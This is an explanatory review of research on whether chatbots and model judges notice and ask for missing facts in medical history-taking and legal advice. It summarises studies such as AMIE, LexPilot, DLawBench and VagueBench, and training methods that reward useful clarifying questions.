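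The physician found that students had obtained an average of 36 of the 55 pieces of history, while the average was 35 in ChatGPT's ratings and 36 in Gemini's. For these items, kappa was 0.89 between each model and the physician, and 0.84 between the two models. For the 19 other items, kappa was 0.62 between ChatGPT and the physician, 0.64 between Gemini and the physician, and 0.72 between the two models.

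The kappa values and the number of items marked as present imply that a model and the physician disagreed on about three of the 55 pieces of history per encounter, and on about three of the 19 other items. Both models scored those 19 items slightly more generously than the physician did, and they agreed with each other more than with the physician. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are a reason not to use a second model as the only check on the first, since two models can make the same mistake.

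Because the study used only one physician, it can't show how often two physicians would have agreed. The published confidence intervals, such as 0.86 to 0.93, appear to have been calculated as if the 660 ratings were independent, but the ratings come from 12 conversations about a single case. Nolan and Burke did prepare their material carefully. When an actor gave wrong information, which happened about once per encounter, they removed both the statement and the matching item before scoring. The same correction would work when a simulated user invents a fact.

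### What a model judge can take over

Checking whether a chatbot asked for a listed fact is the easiest part of the review to hand over to a model. Having a model judge how the chatbot worded the question seems feasible too. Ivey and colleagues had three experts and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the same 100 excerpts, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance. The experts agreed with one another at 0.68 on leading questions and 0.62 on unclear ones. Gemini agreed with the experts' median rating at 0.70 on leading questions and 0.60 on unclear ones. This comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the median of three ratings is steadier than any one person's rating, but a model that agrees this closely with experts could reasonably screen transcripts for leading questions.

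Models can match experts' ratings closely overall and still miss rare problems. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) had two clinicians and a panel of three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast) read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations to see whether chatbots gave in to patients' demands. On that question, the panel's majority vote matched each clinician almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.96. But one clinician found 5 conversations in which the chatbot avoided the issue and the other found 10, while the panel found none.

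Finding missed questions is the part of the review least suitable for automation. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini could tell when a medical answer left out something important. The models scored a complete answer above an incomplete one between 49% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If clinicians had used these scores to choose which answers to read, they would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

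Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge wanted warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. In one of the study's two collections, GPT-4.1 stood in for the clinicians by applying criteria they had written. But in the other, clinicians marked the omissions themselves, and no judge did better than 56%. The study concerns answers rather than questions, but noticing an unasked question requires the same skill as noticing an omission from an answer. A judge that lacks this skill will miss the same failures that a fact list misses.

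Model judges can also be stricter than clinicians about safety. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury of models came within one point of clinicians' ratings 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the item, but it scored responses 0.95 points lower on average for clinical safety. Counting any rating within one point as agreement hides such a consistent difference. The researchers consider it desirable for the jury to err towards strictness. That is reasonable when the aim is to catch dangerous responses, but such a jury would exaggerate how often a chatbot is unsafe.

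Whether a model can judge the final decision depends on the kind of case. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight judges with physicians on five clinical tasks, and none matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, compared with 28% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5. On cases about managing patients, Claude had the highest agreement with physicians, at 84%, compared with 95% between physicians. Newer models may do better, but a tester can't assume that a judge that works for one kind of case will work for another.

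*AI Consilium* (2026) argues for checking a judge's ratings against physicians' on each criterion separately. It cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the judges into a jury helped little.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, provide a formal way to make this check. It works as follows:

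1. At least three people rate every item, and the judge rates the same items. About 100 items are often enough.
2. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with three human ratings for each.
3. It replaces one of the three ratings with the judge's and recalculates the agreement.
4. The judge passes if, after allowing for sampling error, disagreement rises by no more than 10%.

For example, if the three people agree at 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30 and is allowed to rise to 0.33, so agreement must stay above 0.67 when the judge is on the panel. An earlier paper, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), required the same people to rate every item, which is impractical when busy professionals each read only a few transcripts.

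Across 20 collections of ratings, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 judge-collection pairs (35.3%). When each judge used its best prompt, the share rose to 47.3%. A tester who tries several prompts should run the final test on fresh items, since one prompt may pass by luck. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2, because the human raters then have hardly any shared standard for a judge to preserve.

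If a judge passes the check for relevance and clarity, it could rate those items on the form above for every conversation. Experts would still rate missed questions and safety in a sample of conversations, and would review a few of the judge's ratings. The tester should repeat the check whenever the judge or the subject of the conversations changes.

### When experts disagree about the right question

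Experts seem to disagree more about how a chatbot seeks missing facts than about most other things it does. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about seeking missing context and on 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. The pattern was similar in *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health*, where three raters assessed a chatbot that interviews patients about their living conditions. They largely agreed on whether it adapted its questions, but less on whether it had collected enough information, and their comments mentioned missed chances to probe further.

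When reviewers disagree, the case itself may be the cause. Physicians' odds of disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when a request lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A tester should therefore check a disputed case for gaps before blaming the reviewers, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

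If the case is sound, each reviewer can write down an answer from the user that would change the decision or call for urgent action. Suppose one reviewer wants the chatbot to ask whether the tenant is behind on rent, and another finds that intrusive. If nobody can name an answer that would affect the grant, the question isn't necessary. A question about the smell is different, because the answer "Yes, and I feel dizzy" would change what the tenant should do next.

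Several questions may pass this check at the same point in the conversation. Two doctors might reasonably begin with different questions about a headache, as long as both soon ask how suddenly it started. The tester should then accept either first question rather than have the experts vote for one, which would treat one doctor's habit as the correct answer.

Majority votes are also risky when reviewers are judging whether a chatbot missed a danger. Two reviewers can overlook something that the third knows from experience, and a two-to-one vote may then discard a valuable comment. A fourth expert should look at such cases without knowing which reviewer gave which judgment. If the experts remain divided, the tester can calculate the results under each view and report whether the ranking of the models changes.

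## Results in medicine and law

Researchers first split medical exam cases into parts and gave the parts to a simulated patient, to test whether models could gather the facts themselves.

### Early tests with exam cases

In the 2024 *MediQ* study, Li, Balachandran and colleagues let models such as GPT-3.5 question the simulated patient before choosing an answer. Telling the models to ask questions made them less accurate than answering at once. Having a model estimate its confidence and ask only when it was unsure worked better. This raised accuracy by 22.3%, though it was still lower than with the full record. Accuracy is only a rough measure of how good the models' questions were, because they can guess many of these answers.

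Johri and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *CRAFT-MD*, which covers 2,000 cases from 12 medical specialties. One language model played the patient, another graded the diagnoses, and medical experts checked the results. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and LLaMA-2-7b all diagnosed less accurately when they had to interview the patient than when they read the case summary. They also often failed to ask about relevant parts of the history. The main weakness of both studies today is that the models they tested are several generations old. Their simulated patients also answered from tidy exam records.

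### AMIE, with actors and then with patients

Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to interview patients and suggest diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) compared AMIE's first version, based on the language model PaLM 2, with primary care physicians. Trained actors played the patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, the UK and India, chatting by text without knowing whether AMIE or a physician was replying. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26.

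The main weakness is that the physicians had to work by text chat, which few of them use to see patients. AMIE diagnosed about as accurately from the physicians' conversations as from its own, so the physicians had apparently gathered much the same information and AMIE had interpreted it better. The ratings therefore don't show that AMIE drew out more facts.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* extended the comparison to treatment decisions over several visits, with 21 physicians and 100 scenarios. Actors again played the patients. An actor's script contains the facts that matter, but a real patient may have forgotten the decisive fact or never noticed it.

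In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra medical training. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

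Eight weeks after each appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's chart. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the first three entries in 75%. Clinicians who didn't know which list came from AMIE rated its lists about as highly as the physicians'. They also judged its treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the physicians' plans, but found the physicians' more practical and cost-effective.

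The 90% figure has a serious weakness because the physicians received AMIE's transcript and list before the appointment, so the list may have influenced the diagnosis recorded in the chart. The blinded comparison has the same problem, because the physicians could borrow AMIE's ideas. The figure also doesn't measure how much AMIE's questions contributed, since common complaints often have common causes that AMIE might have listed without asking anything. Lists written from each patient's first message alone would provide a baseline.

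The patients also had easier cases than those a public chatbot will handle. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. The study therefore can't show whether AMIE would ask about a dangerous symptom soon enough. Patients reported high satisfaction, but they filled in the survey after the supervising physician had answered their concerns and corrected any errors, so their satisfaction may be partly due to the physician.

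### A hidden human in a walk-in clinic

*A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans* (Li, Tauseef and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of questioning patients by text before they saw a doctor. The study took place at a walk-in clinic near Toronto and included 45 patients. All were told they were using a chatbot, but only 16 were, and it ran on GPT-4. Another 13 answered a fixed questionnaire, and 16 wrote to a health professional. All three methods started from the same 15 questions, but the chatbot and the professional could reword them, skip some or add others.

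Two researchers judged whether each answer was clear, detailed, informative and relevant, and nobody had to make a diagnosis. For example, "Yes, the pill" is an unclear answer to a question about medicines.

| | Questionnaire | GPT-4 chatbot | Hidden professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory first answers followed up | None | 8 of 37 | 22 of 41 |
| Unclear first answers followed up | None | 1 of 20 | 9 of 15 |
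| Satisfactory answers in the end | 79.7% | 88.2% | 92.1% |

The chatbot followed up on 8 of the 26 answers that lacked detail and got a satisfactory answer in 7 of those 8 cases. Much of its advantage over the questionnaire came from how it worded its questions. A patient with ear pain answered the questionnaire's item on symptoms by repeating that their ear hurt. When the chatbot asked another patient what symptoms an insect bite was causing, the patient reported a rash, itching, redness and swelling.

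One item on the list covered tobacco, alcohol and recreational drugs together, even though the chatbot was instructed not to combine questions. Half of the chatbot's patients gave a satisfactory first answer, compared with 75% of the professional's. After follow-up questions, these shares rose to 62.5% and 100%.

The main weakness is that the researchers scored the form of the answers rather than their medical value. A patient could answer all 15 questions perfectly without anyone asking about the symptom that mattered. One of the chatbot's patients had expected "more profound questions about my reason for being here". The professional also followed up 26 answers that were already satisfactory, and the scores don't show whether those follow-ups were medically useful or unnecessary. With so few patients, the small difference between the chatbot's and the professional's final scores could easily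 be due to chance.

### Predicting verdicts from incomplete stories

Court judgments are a convenient source of legal test cases because they record the facts of a dispute, the reasons for the decision and the outcome. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 432 Chinese civil judgments to create pairs of conversations between a client and a legal adviser. One conversation in each pair is complete, and the other lacks facts on which the court's decision depended. A language model wrote the conversations, and two legal experts checked and corrected them.

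The researchers first checked whether people leave such facts out. Eight law students and eight students without legal training read real cases for two minutes each, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. Each case had two decisive facts. The students without legal training left out at least one in 44% of their messages, compared with 21% for the law students.

GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 then replied to the incomplete messages. They mentioned the missing information in only 4% to 7% of replies and predicted the verdict anyway in 34% to 41%. In one case, a farmer had taken a neighbour's sheep after her flock ate his crops, and the two had signed a document after the police mediated. The neighbour later carried off 500 bundles of his cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5 told the farmer he could certainly sue for their value. It never asked about the document's terms, which may have given her the cornstalks.

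In the main test, published in October 2026, ten newer models were told to check for missing facts and ask about them one at a time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash played the client, and DeepSeek-R1 scored the replies. After asking at most three questions, each model predicted whether the court would support, partly support or dismiss each of the client's claims. The table gives averages over five runs for eight of the ten models. The verdict scores are weighted kappas, which measure agreement with the court.

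| Model | Noticed that facts were missing | Wrongly treated a complete story as incomplete | Asked a useful question when told to ask | Verdict score without asking | Verdict score after asking | Verdict score with full facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 39% | 74% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 39% | 73% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 38% | 69% | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
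| GLM-5.3 | 78% | 47% | 69% | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72% | 52% | 68% | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 72% | 45% | 61% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| LegalOne-8B (legal) | 77% | 41% | 62% | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| LawLLM-7B (legal) | 32% | 47% | 39% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

On average across the ten models, asking questions closed only about a quarter of the gap between the score without questions and the score with full facts. Models also often asked for more information when the story was already complete. The useful-question score is lenient because one relevant question in two attempts was enough. Models had the most trouble with disputes over amounts, such as how much of a loan was still owed.

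Asking poor questions seems to be worse than asking none. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues built conversations in which three questions either recovered the missing facts or missed them entirely. Claude Opus 5's verdict score was 0.56 with the useful questions and 0.39 with the useless ones, compared with 0.43 when it didn't ask any. Even with the missing facts, it scored below the 0.65 it got from reading the complete conversation, which is consistent with the earlier finding that models use facts less well when they arrive gradually.

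Scores fell further when clients were less straightforward. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.52 to 0.48 when the client's first relevant answer was vague, and to 0.45 when the client first gave incomplete or mistaken information and then corrected it.

The main weakness is that the simulated client may know things a real client wouldn't know when first seeking advice, because the facts come from a court that had examined evidence from both sides. DeepSeek models also wrote the conversations, played the client and scored the replies, while another DeepSeek model was among those tested. Legal experts agreed with the scoring model on 89% of a sample of its decisions about useful questions, which reduces the concern about bias but doesn't remove it.

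### Clients who misunderstand their own case

A client may also be wrong about the facts they do supply. *DLawBench* (June 2026) tests for this with 461 cases from Chinese and US court opinions. For each fact, legal experts recorded what the client believes and what the court found. In an average case, the court corrected, narrowed or rejected the client's version of about two thirds of the facts.

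The model interviews a simulated client for up to ten turns and then writes a legal memo. A panel of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the conversation and memo, but no judge scores a model from its own company. The panel agreed with legal experts on 95.5% of the 422 items checked.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models. Its memos covered 84% of the listed facts, but it met only 58% of the experts' requirements for questions and checks, and 54% of those for legal analysis. GLM-5.1 had a wider gap. It covered 77% of the facts but met 36% of the requirements for questions and checks.

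The gap between the scores for facts and questions is hard to interpret, which is the main weakness for readers interested in whether chatbots ask for what they need. Judges are told to count a fact as covered if the memo discusses the related topic, even inaccurately. Some of the requirements for questions cannot be met by questioning the client. In a US case about police who failed to enforce a restraining order, two of the six items call for subpoenaing phone records and taking sworn testimony from officers. The fact score is therefore probably too high and the question score too low.

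In one conversation, a client believed their employer had underpaid their bonus by treating them as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 asked many relevant questions, and its memo covered 95% of the facts. But it accepted the client's theory without first finding out whether any contract or policy promised the bonus, and it scored zero for legal analysis.

Another client, who was withdrawn, complained about an online post that accused the family of child abuse. The client avoided saying whether the child's face was hidden in the post's photo or whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. Kimi-K2.6 assumed the answers that favoured the client. Its memo treated the child as identifiable and the accusation as false.

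Across the models, scores fell most with withdrawn clients and with dependent clients, who rely on the lawyer to lead. They fell much less with adversarial clients, who challenge the lawyer, presumably because people who argue also reveal a lot. A test with only cooperative clients would therefore overestimate how well a model serves the people who need the most help.

### What lawyers found in chatbot transcripts

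In both legal benchmarks, the model is told that it is a legal adviser and how to ask the client questions. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, November 2026) instead tested chatbots with ordinary requests for help, based on 65 US court cases in which people without a law licence had unlawfully given legal advice. Each user described a problem and then made three requests, such as asking the chatbot to draft a document. The study covered 23 models from 2023 to 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

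By the courts' standards, 58.4% of the 26,910 replies contained legal advice rather than general information, and newer models gave advice more often. The researchers left out the user's state in half of the conversations. This hidden fact is often decisive because US law differs between states. Yet including the state raised the share of replies with advice by a median of only 4.4 percentage points. A chatbot can give advice without knowing the state if it makes its assumption clear. GPT-5.5 Pro did this in a separate example about a worker who had shouted "I resign", beginning its reply with "Assuming you're in California".

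Four attorneys each reviewed ten transcripts in their own field (immigration, foreclosure or personal injury). In all three fields, they found that chatbots failed to ask for facts needed for a sound analysis. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 and an older DeepSeek model didn't ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries. The attorney who noticed this said clients tend to focus on broken bones.

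In the foreclosure cases, users asked how to stop the forced sale of their home. Several chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, suggested legal ways to stop it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney would first have asked about the owner's finances and whether a delay would help, because some owners would be better off selling the house themselves. The missing facts here concern the user's goal, and Taylor thought librarians should ask a similar question about purpose.

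Asking can also put a user at risk. In one immigration transcript, a chatbot asked about an expired visa, past arrests and earlier deportations. A lawyer would need to know these things too, but the law protects what a client tells a lawyer, and conversations with a chatbot have no such protection.

These reviews identify kinds of failure but not how common they are. They cover only two court cases per field, and the attorneys had read the court's decision before judging the chatbots, which may have made the missing questions seem more obvious. The user's messages were also fixed in advance, so if a chatbot asked a good question, the user ignored it and moved on to the next request. The study therefore can't show whether asking would have led to better advice.

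### Does legal knowledge lead to better questions?

The results for LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in Chinese law, suggest that knowledge helps a model detect missing facts more than it helps the model ask for them. In *LexPilot*, it was better at telling complete stories from incomplete ones than all five freely downloadable general models, which include GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but its questions were worse than those of most general models. It predicted verdicts from full facts slightly better than Qwen3.8-Max (0.49 against 0.47), but it asked a useful question in 62% of cases, against 68% for Qwen3.8-Max.

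Legal knowledge still matters for asking useful questions. Across LexPilot's ten models, those that scored higher on verdicts when given the full facts also tended to ask a larger share of useful questions, with a correlation of 0.95. LawLLM-7B, which did badly on both measures, accounts for much of this, but the correlation is still 0.77 without it. A model that can't apply the law probably can't tell which facts the law makes important. Law students also left fewer decisive facts out of their messages than other students did, which is consistent with this explanation.

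Turning a gap in the facts into a question that a client can answer seems to take a further skill, because the model has to translate a legal requirement into everyday terms and ask for a particular fact. But LegalOne-8B is a small model, and the comparison includes no general model of similar size, so its weaker questions may be due to its size rather than its legal training.

LegalOne-8B also came last in *DLawBench*, where it met only 9.5% of the requirements for questions and checks. This is weaker evidence about its questioning, because the test also requires a strict machine-readable format for every message and a long memo at the end, and a small model may struggle with both.

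### Why a history-taking system may do better

AMIE's results in the Boston clinic look more encouraging than the attorneys' comments on general chatbots, but they don't show that chatbots handle medicine better than law. AMIE interviewed real patients, while none of the three legal studies involved a real client. The legal cases also depended on contested facts and documents, whereas in medicine a physical examination or blood test can later provide information that didn't come up in the conversation.

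AMIE's design may still give it an advantage over a general chatbot. According to Brodeur and colleagues, it keeps an updated summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of information gaps, and uses them to choose its next question. Before offering an assessment, it takes the history, tries to distinguish between the remaining diagnoses, summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it. These steps address failures described earlier, such as overlooking a gap, answering too soon or misusing an answer.

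AMIE's setting also made questions more welcome. The patients had agreed to an interview and had a doctor's appointment to follow, so they didn't need an immediate answer. Users of general chatbots often send an incomplete first message, as in the Oxford trial, but usually expect a useful reply straight away, and the companies' instructions encourage the chatbot to give one.

But telling a chatbot to take a history isn't enough. The walk-in clinic's chatbot was told to do so and given a list of questions, but it accepted most poor answers. It ran on GPT-4, so a newer model might do better with the same instructions. In the Kyoto study, a detailed prompt helped a model that reasoned before replying, so better instructions may help too.

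The Boston study doesn't show how much of AMIE's performance came from its design and how much from the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because every patient used the same system. A fairer test would run Gemini 2.5 Pro twice on the same simulated cases, once with AMIE's phases and notes and once with a plain instruction to help the patient. If both versions gathered the same number of decisive facts, the underlying model would account for the performance.

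## How general-purpose models behave, and what prompting and training change

A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't designed to take a history the way AMIE is, so whether it asks for missing facts depends mostly on its system prompt and training.

### How often models ask unprompted

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured those habits with VagueBench. They gave seven models incomplete requests and a system prompt that read only "You are a helpful assistant." The table shows how often each model's first reply was a question.

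| Model | Goal unclear, details given | Little more than a topic given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Each percentage is out of 250 requests, so GPT-5.4's 10.8% is 27 questions and Claude's 8.4% is 21. That difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 asked much more often when the request was little more than a topic, but Claude didn't.

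These rates depend on what counts as asking. A model judge labels each first reply as a question or an answer, and it is instructed to label a substantive reply as an answer even if it ends with an optional question. If a chatbot lists five restaurants and then asks about the budget, its reply counts as an answer. The conversation ends there, so the simulated user never gives the budget. The table therefore probably understates how often the models asked for anything at all.

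*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, uses three labels for how an agent handles missing information: it asks, it states an assumption and proceeds, or it shows no sign of noticing the gap. These labels distinguish a stated assumption, such as "I'll assume you want dinner for two", from a silent guess. A full answer followed by a question would need a fourth label.

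Models also respond to vague requests in other ways. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to write long answers that covered several possible meanings. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked very few questions, and under most methods it almost stopped asking when the user could be expected to correct it later. That is reasonable if corrections are easy, but a tenant who doesn't know the grant's rules can't correct a wrong decision.

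Models ask more often when a request makes no sense without the missing part. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) tested five models on questions with the thing they referred to removed. The models asked for clarification or refused to answer in 33.7% of cases, with little difference between models. They were less accurate when they answered anyway. In the 469 cases where a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version of a question, it was right only on the complete version in 97 and only on the incomplete version in 20. By contrast, a model can write plenty about "Palo Alto Japanese food" without more details, which may be why so few models ask for them.

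### What happens when the test offers a choice

The MT-InfoSeek results from August 2026 seem to show more capable models. The models Huang and colleagues tested almost always noticed that information was missing, but then underestimated how much, chose incomplete sets of facts and stopped too early.

These problems get worse as more facts are missing. In the main experiments on puzzles, the program answered truthfully but chose replies that kept as many solutions open as possible. To check whether this harsh rule caused the decline, the researchers reran the gene-regulation problems with random replies and with helpful ones. Final sufficiency still fell by 25 to 42 percentage points across the four models tested as the number of missing facts rose from one to four.

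On the logic puzzles, a poor first question did little harm if a good one followed. Final sufficiency differed by at most 5 points for 12 of the 14 models and at most 10 for the other two. This comparison leaves out conversations in which the second question was also poor, so it shows that models can recover, but not that they usually do.

A model was more likely to recover with a good second question if it had considered a larger share of the needed facts in the reasoning it wrote before its first question. Merely writing that more information was necessary made almost no difference. A general instruction to "watch for missing information" may therefore help less than one that makes the model list the conditions in the rule.

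Persistence also mattered more as more facts were missing. With one missing fact, models that asked better early questions tended to end up with enough information (a correlation of 0.60). With three, that correlation disappeared, while the correlation between the number of turns and ending up with enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66. These figures are rough because they compare only a few models. The second result is also partly arithmetic, since a model that asks for one fact at a time needs more turns to collect three.

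In the clinical cases, models reached the right conclusion more often when they asked questions in the right order, even among conversations in which they gathered every necessary fact. The difference was larger when more facts were missing and the list contained more decoys.

The wrong order may not cause the wrong decision, because the facts are the same in either order and a model that doesn't know the clinical pathway is likely to get both the order and the decision wrong. When Huang and colleagues gave models the full text of the pathways, accuracy rose substantially, though some errors remained, so missing medical knowledge explains much of the difficulty.

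These results are compatible with VagueBench's low ask rates. VagueBench's system prompt never mentions questions, so a model has to ask unprompted, while MT-InfoSeek offers the option of asking at every turn. MT-InfoSeek's puzzles also have one right answer that the model can't reach without the missing facts, whereas a vague request for restaurants allows a passable generic reply.

### Using the user's reply

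A well-chosen question doesn't help if the model can't use the answer. Su and Healey tested this in *Clarification Is Not Enough* (May 2026), using conversations about company accounts. They trained two small, older models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on example conversations that included clarifying questions.

Before training, the models asked on 0.3% and 5.3% of the ambiguous turns, and afterwards they asked on 68% and 71%. But when they asked, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time.

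One example conversation shows why this is difficult. The user asks for the percentage change in sales "in that period", and the assistant asks which product they mean. The user replies, "Frozen Kefir." The model must then combine this reply with the period set by an earlier question, 2018 to 2019, find the two sales figures in a table, and calculate a rise of 12.76%.

Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is the main bottleneck, but two problems weaken their evidence. Their simulated user replied "irrelevant" whenever a question didn't match the expected one, so some wrong answers came from poor questions. The trained models were also right on only 38% and 36% of turns that needed no clarification, so much of the failure comes from difficulty with the accounts themselves.

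Other studies support the conclusion more directly. Huang and colleagues found that models whose questions were about equally informative still differed a lot in how often they won Twenty Questions. Their test with identical transcripts, described earlier, also supports the conclusion, because poor questions can't explain differences between models that were given the same answers.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, October 2026) tried to improve models' decisions about when to ask for clarification, using a program that read a model's internal activity to detect whether the conversation contained enough information. Success was within 0.08 of the level reached with perfect detection, but across four open models the method didn't reliably do better than using the model without it. The study attributes most of the remaining gap to how models use a clarification.

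*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, July 2026) found a similar gap between knowing something and using it. Seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families were given a user's film ratings one at a time. The larger models became better at identifying what type of viewer the user was, but didn't reliably get better at predicting how that user would rate a particular film they hadn't yet rated.

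### Newer models, tested in October 2026

Some newer models do ask more often, but many of their questions are unnecessary. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that operate a web browser for a user, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A simulated user described each of 74 tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements, and would answer up to five questions.

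On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked the user questions in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven models did so in more than 5%. Across all tasks and models, 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about one the user had already stated.

GPT-6 Astra asked more questions but still did worse when the simulated user rephrased the tasks. The share of requirements it met fell by 36%, from 0.675 to about 0.43, the same as the average loss for all nine models. Forcing it to ask a question didn't recover the loss. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the model had acted on what the user said and still got it wrong, so failing to ask questions was only part of the problem.

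Asking questions helped much more in *SWE-Clar* (2026), where models build software for a simulated client, than in LexPilot, the test with Chinese court cases. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 6% without client contact to 49% when it could ask questions, and GLM-5.3 Flash's rose from 5% to 39%. These gains closed 62.3% and 51.5% of the gap between working without client contact and having complete requirements from the start, which implies scores of about 75% and 71% with complete requirements. In LexPilot, asking questions closed only about a quarter of the gap. One likely reason is that a model can often guess a verdict but can hardly guess the specification of a whole program.

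Both October studies gave models an explicit way to contact the user, so their results are closer to MT-InfoSeek's than to VagueBench's. They don't show how often the newest chatbots ask questions in ordinary conversation.

### What a prompt changes

Zhang and colleagues changed only the system prompt to test the effect of inviting the model to ask questions. The new prompt added, "When you think it is necessary, you may ask the user a question", and limited the model to one question at a time.

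Qwen3.5-27B's ask rate rose from 1.6% to 38.4% on requests with an unclear goal, and from 2.0% to 47.2% on those that gave little more than a topic. So the model could ask but rarely did so by default. However, its ask rate on complete requests also rose, from 1.6% to 42.8%. If it received equal numbers of complete requests and bare topics, only 52% of the conversations in which it asked would have needed a question, compared with 50% if it asked at random.

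The prompted model's questions also recovered few hidden facts, 0.22 per turn when the goal was unclear and 0.38 when the model had only a topic. A different prompt might work. This one doesn't define "necessary", but a prompt for the heating grant could tell the model to check each condition in the rule and ask only about those that could still change the decision.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found the same problem in September in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* The models they prompted either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore used separate rewards to train two skills, deciding when to ask and asking useful questions. The first reward depends on whether the model was right to ask. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that another, fixed model assigns to the correct answer.

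### Does training discourage questions?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low ask rates to post-training, the stage in which a company turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. Much of this training scores each reply separately. A complete-looking answer can get a high score immediately, while a question helps only after the user replies. A model trained this way would learn to answer first even when a question would lead to a better conversation.

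Several findings fit this explanation. Larger models weren't consistently better at asking, so the cause is probably not a lack of general ability. One added sentence made Qwen3.5-27B ask far more often, and Su and Healey raised their models' ask rates to about 70% with only ordinary training on example conversations. Pranav M R and colleagues also describe earlier work by Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi, who judged clarifying questions by what happened in simulated later turns. That method counts a question's delayed benefit, which is missed when replies are judged singly.

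This evidence is indirect because it shows that models can learn to ask, but not why they had stopped or never started. Training examples may contain few clarifying questions, regardless of how replies are rewarded. A low ask rate can also be a company's deliberate choice, as noted earlier. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same requests, score one on its first reply and the other on the finished conversation, and compare their ask rates.

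### How DialogGRPO trains a model to ask

Zhang and colleagues' own training method, DialogGRPO, rewards each question according to what it brings out and where it leads. It prepares all the practice conversations before training begins:

1. It starts with the facts in an incomplete request. A separate model, GLM-5.1, sees the hidden facts and proposes several questions.
2. A simulated user answers each question, and a program records which new facts came out.
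3. Each new collection of facts becomes a point in a graph, from which GLM-5.1 proposes further questions. Two conversations that have gathered the same facts in a different order meet at the same point.
4. A path ends when all the facts are known, when a language model judges that they are enough, or when the conversation reaches a length limit.
5. The program scores every question and compares it with the other questions proposed at the same point.
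6. The model in training learns to imitate the better questions more strongly than the worse ones.

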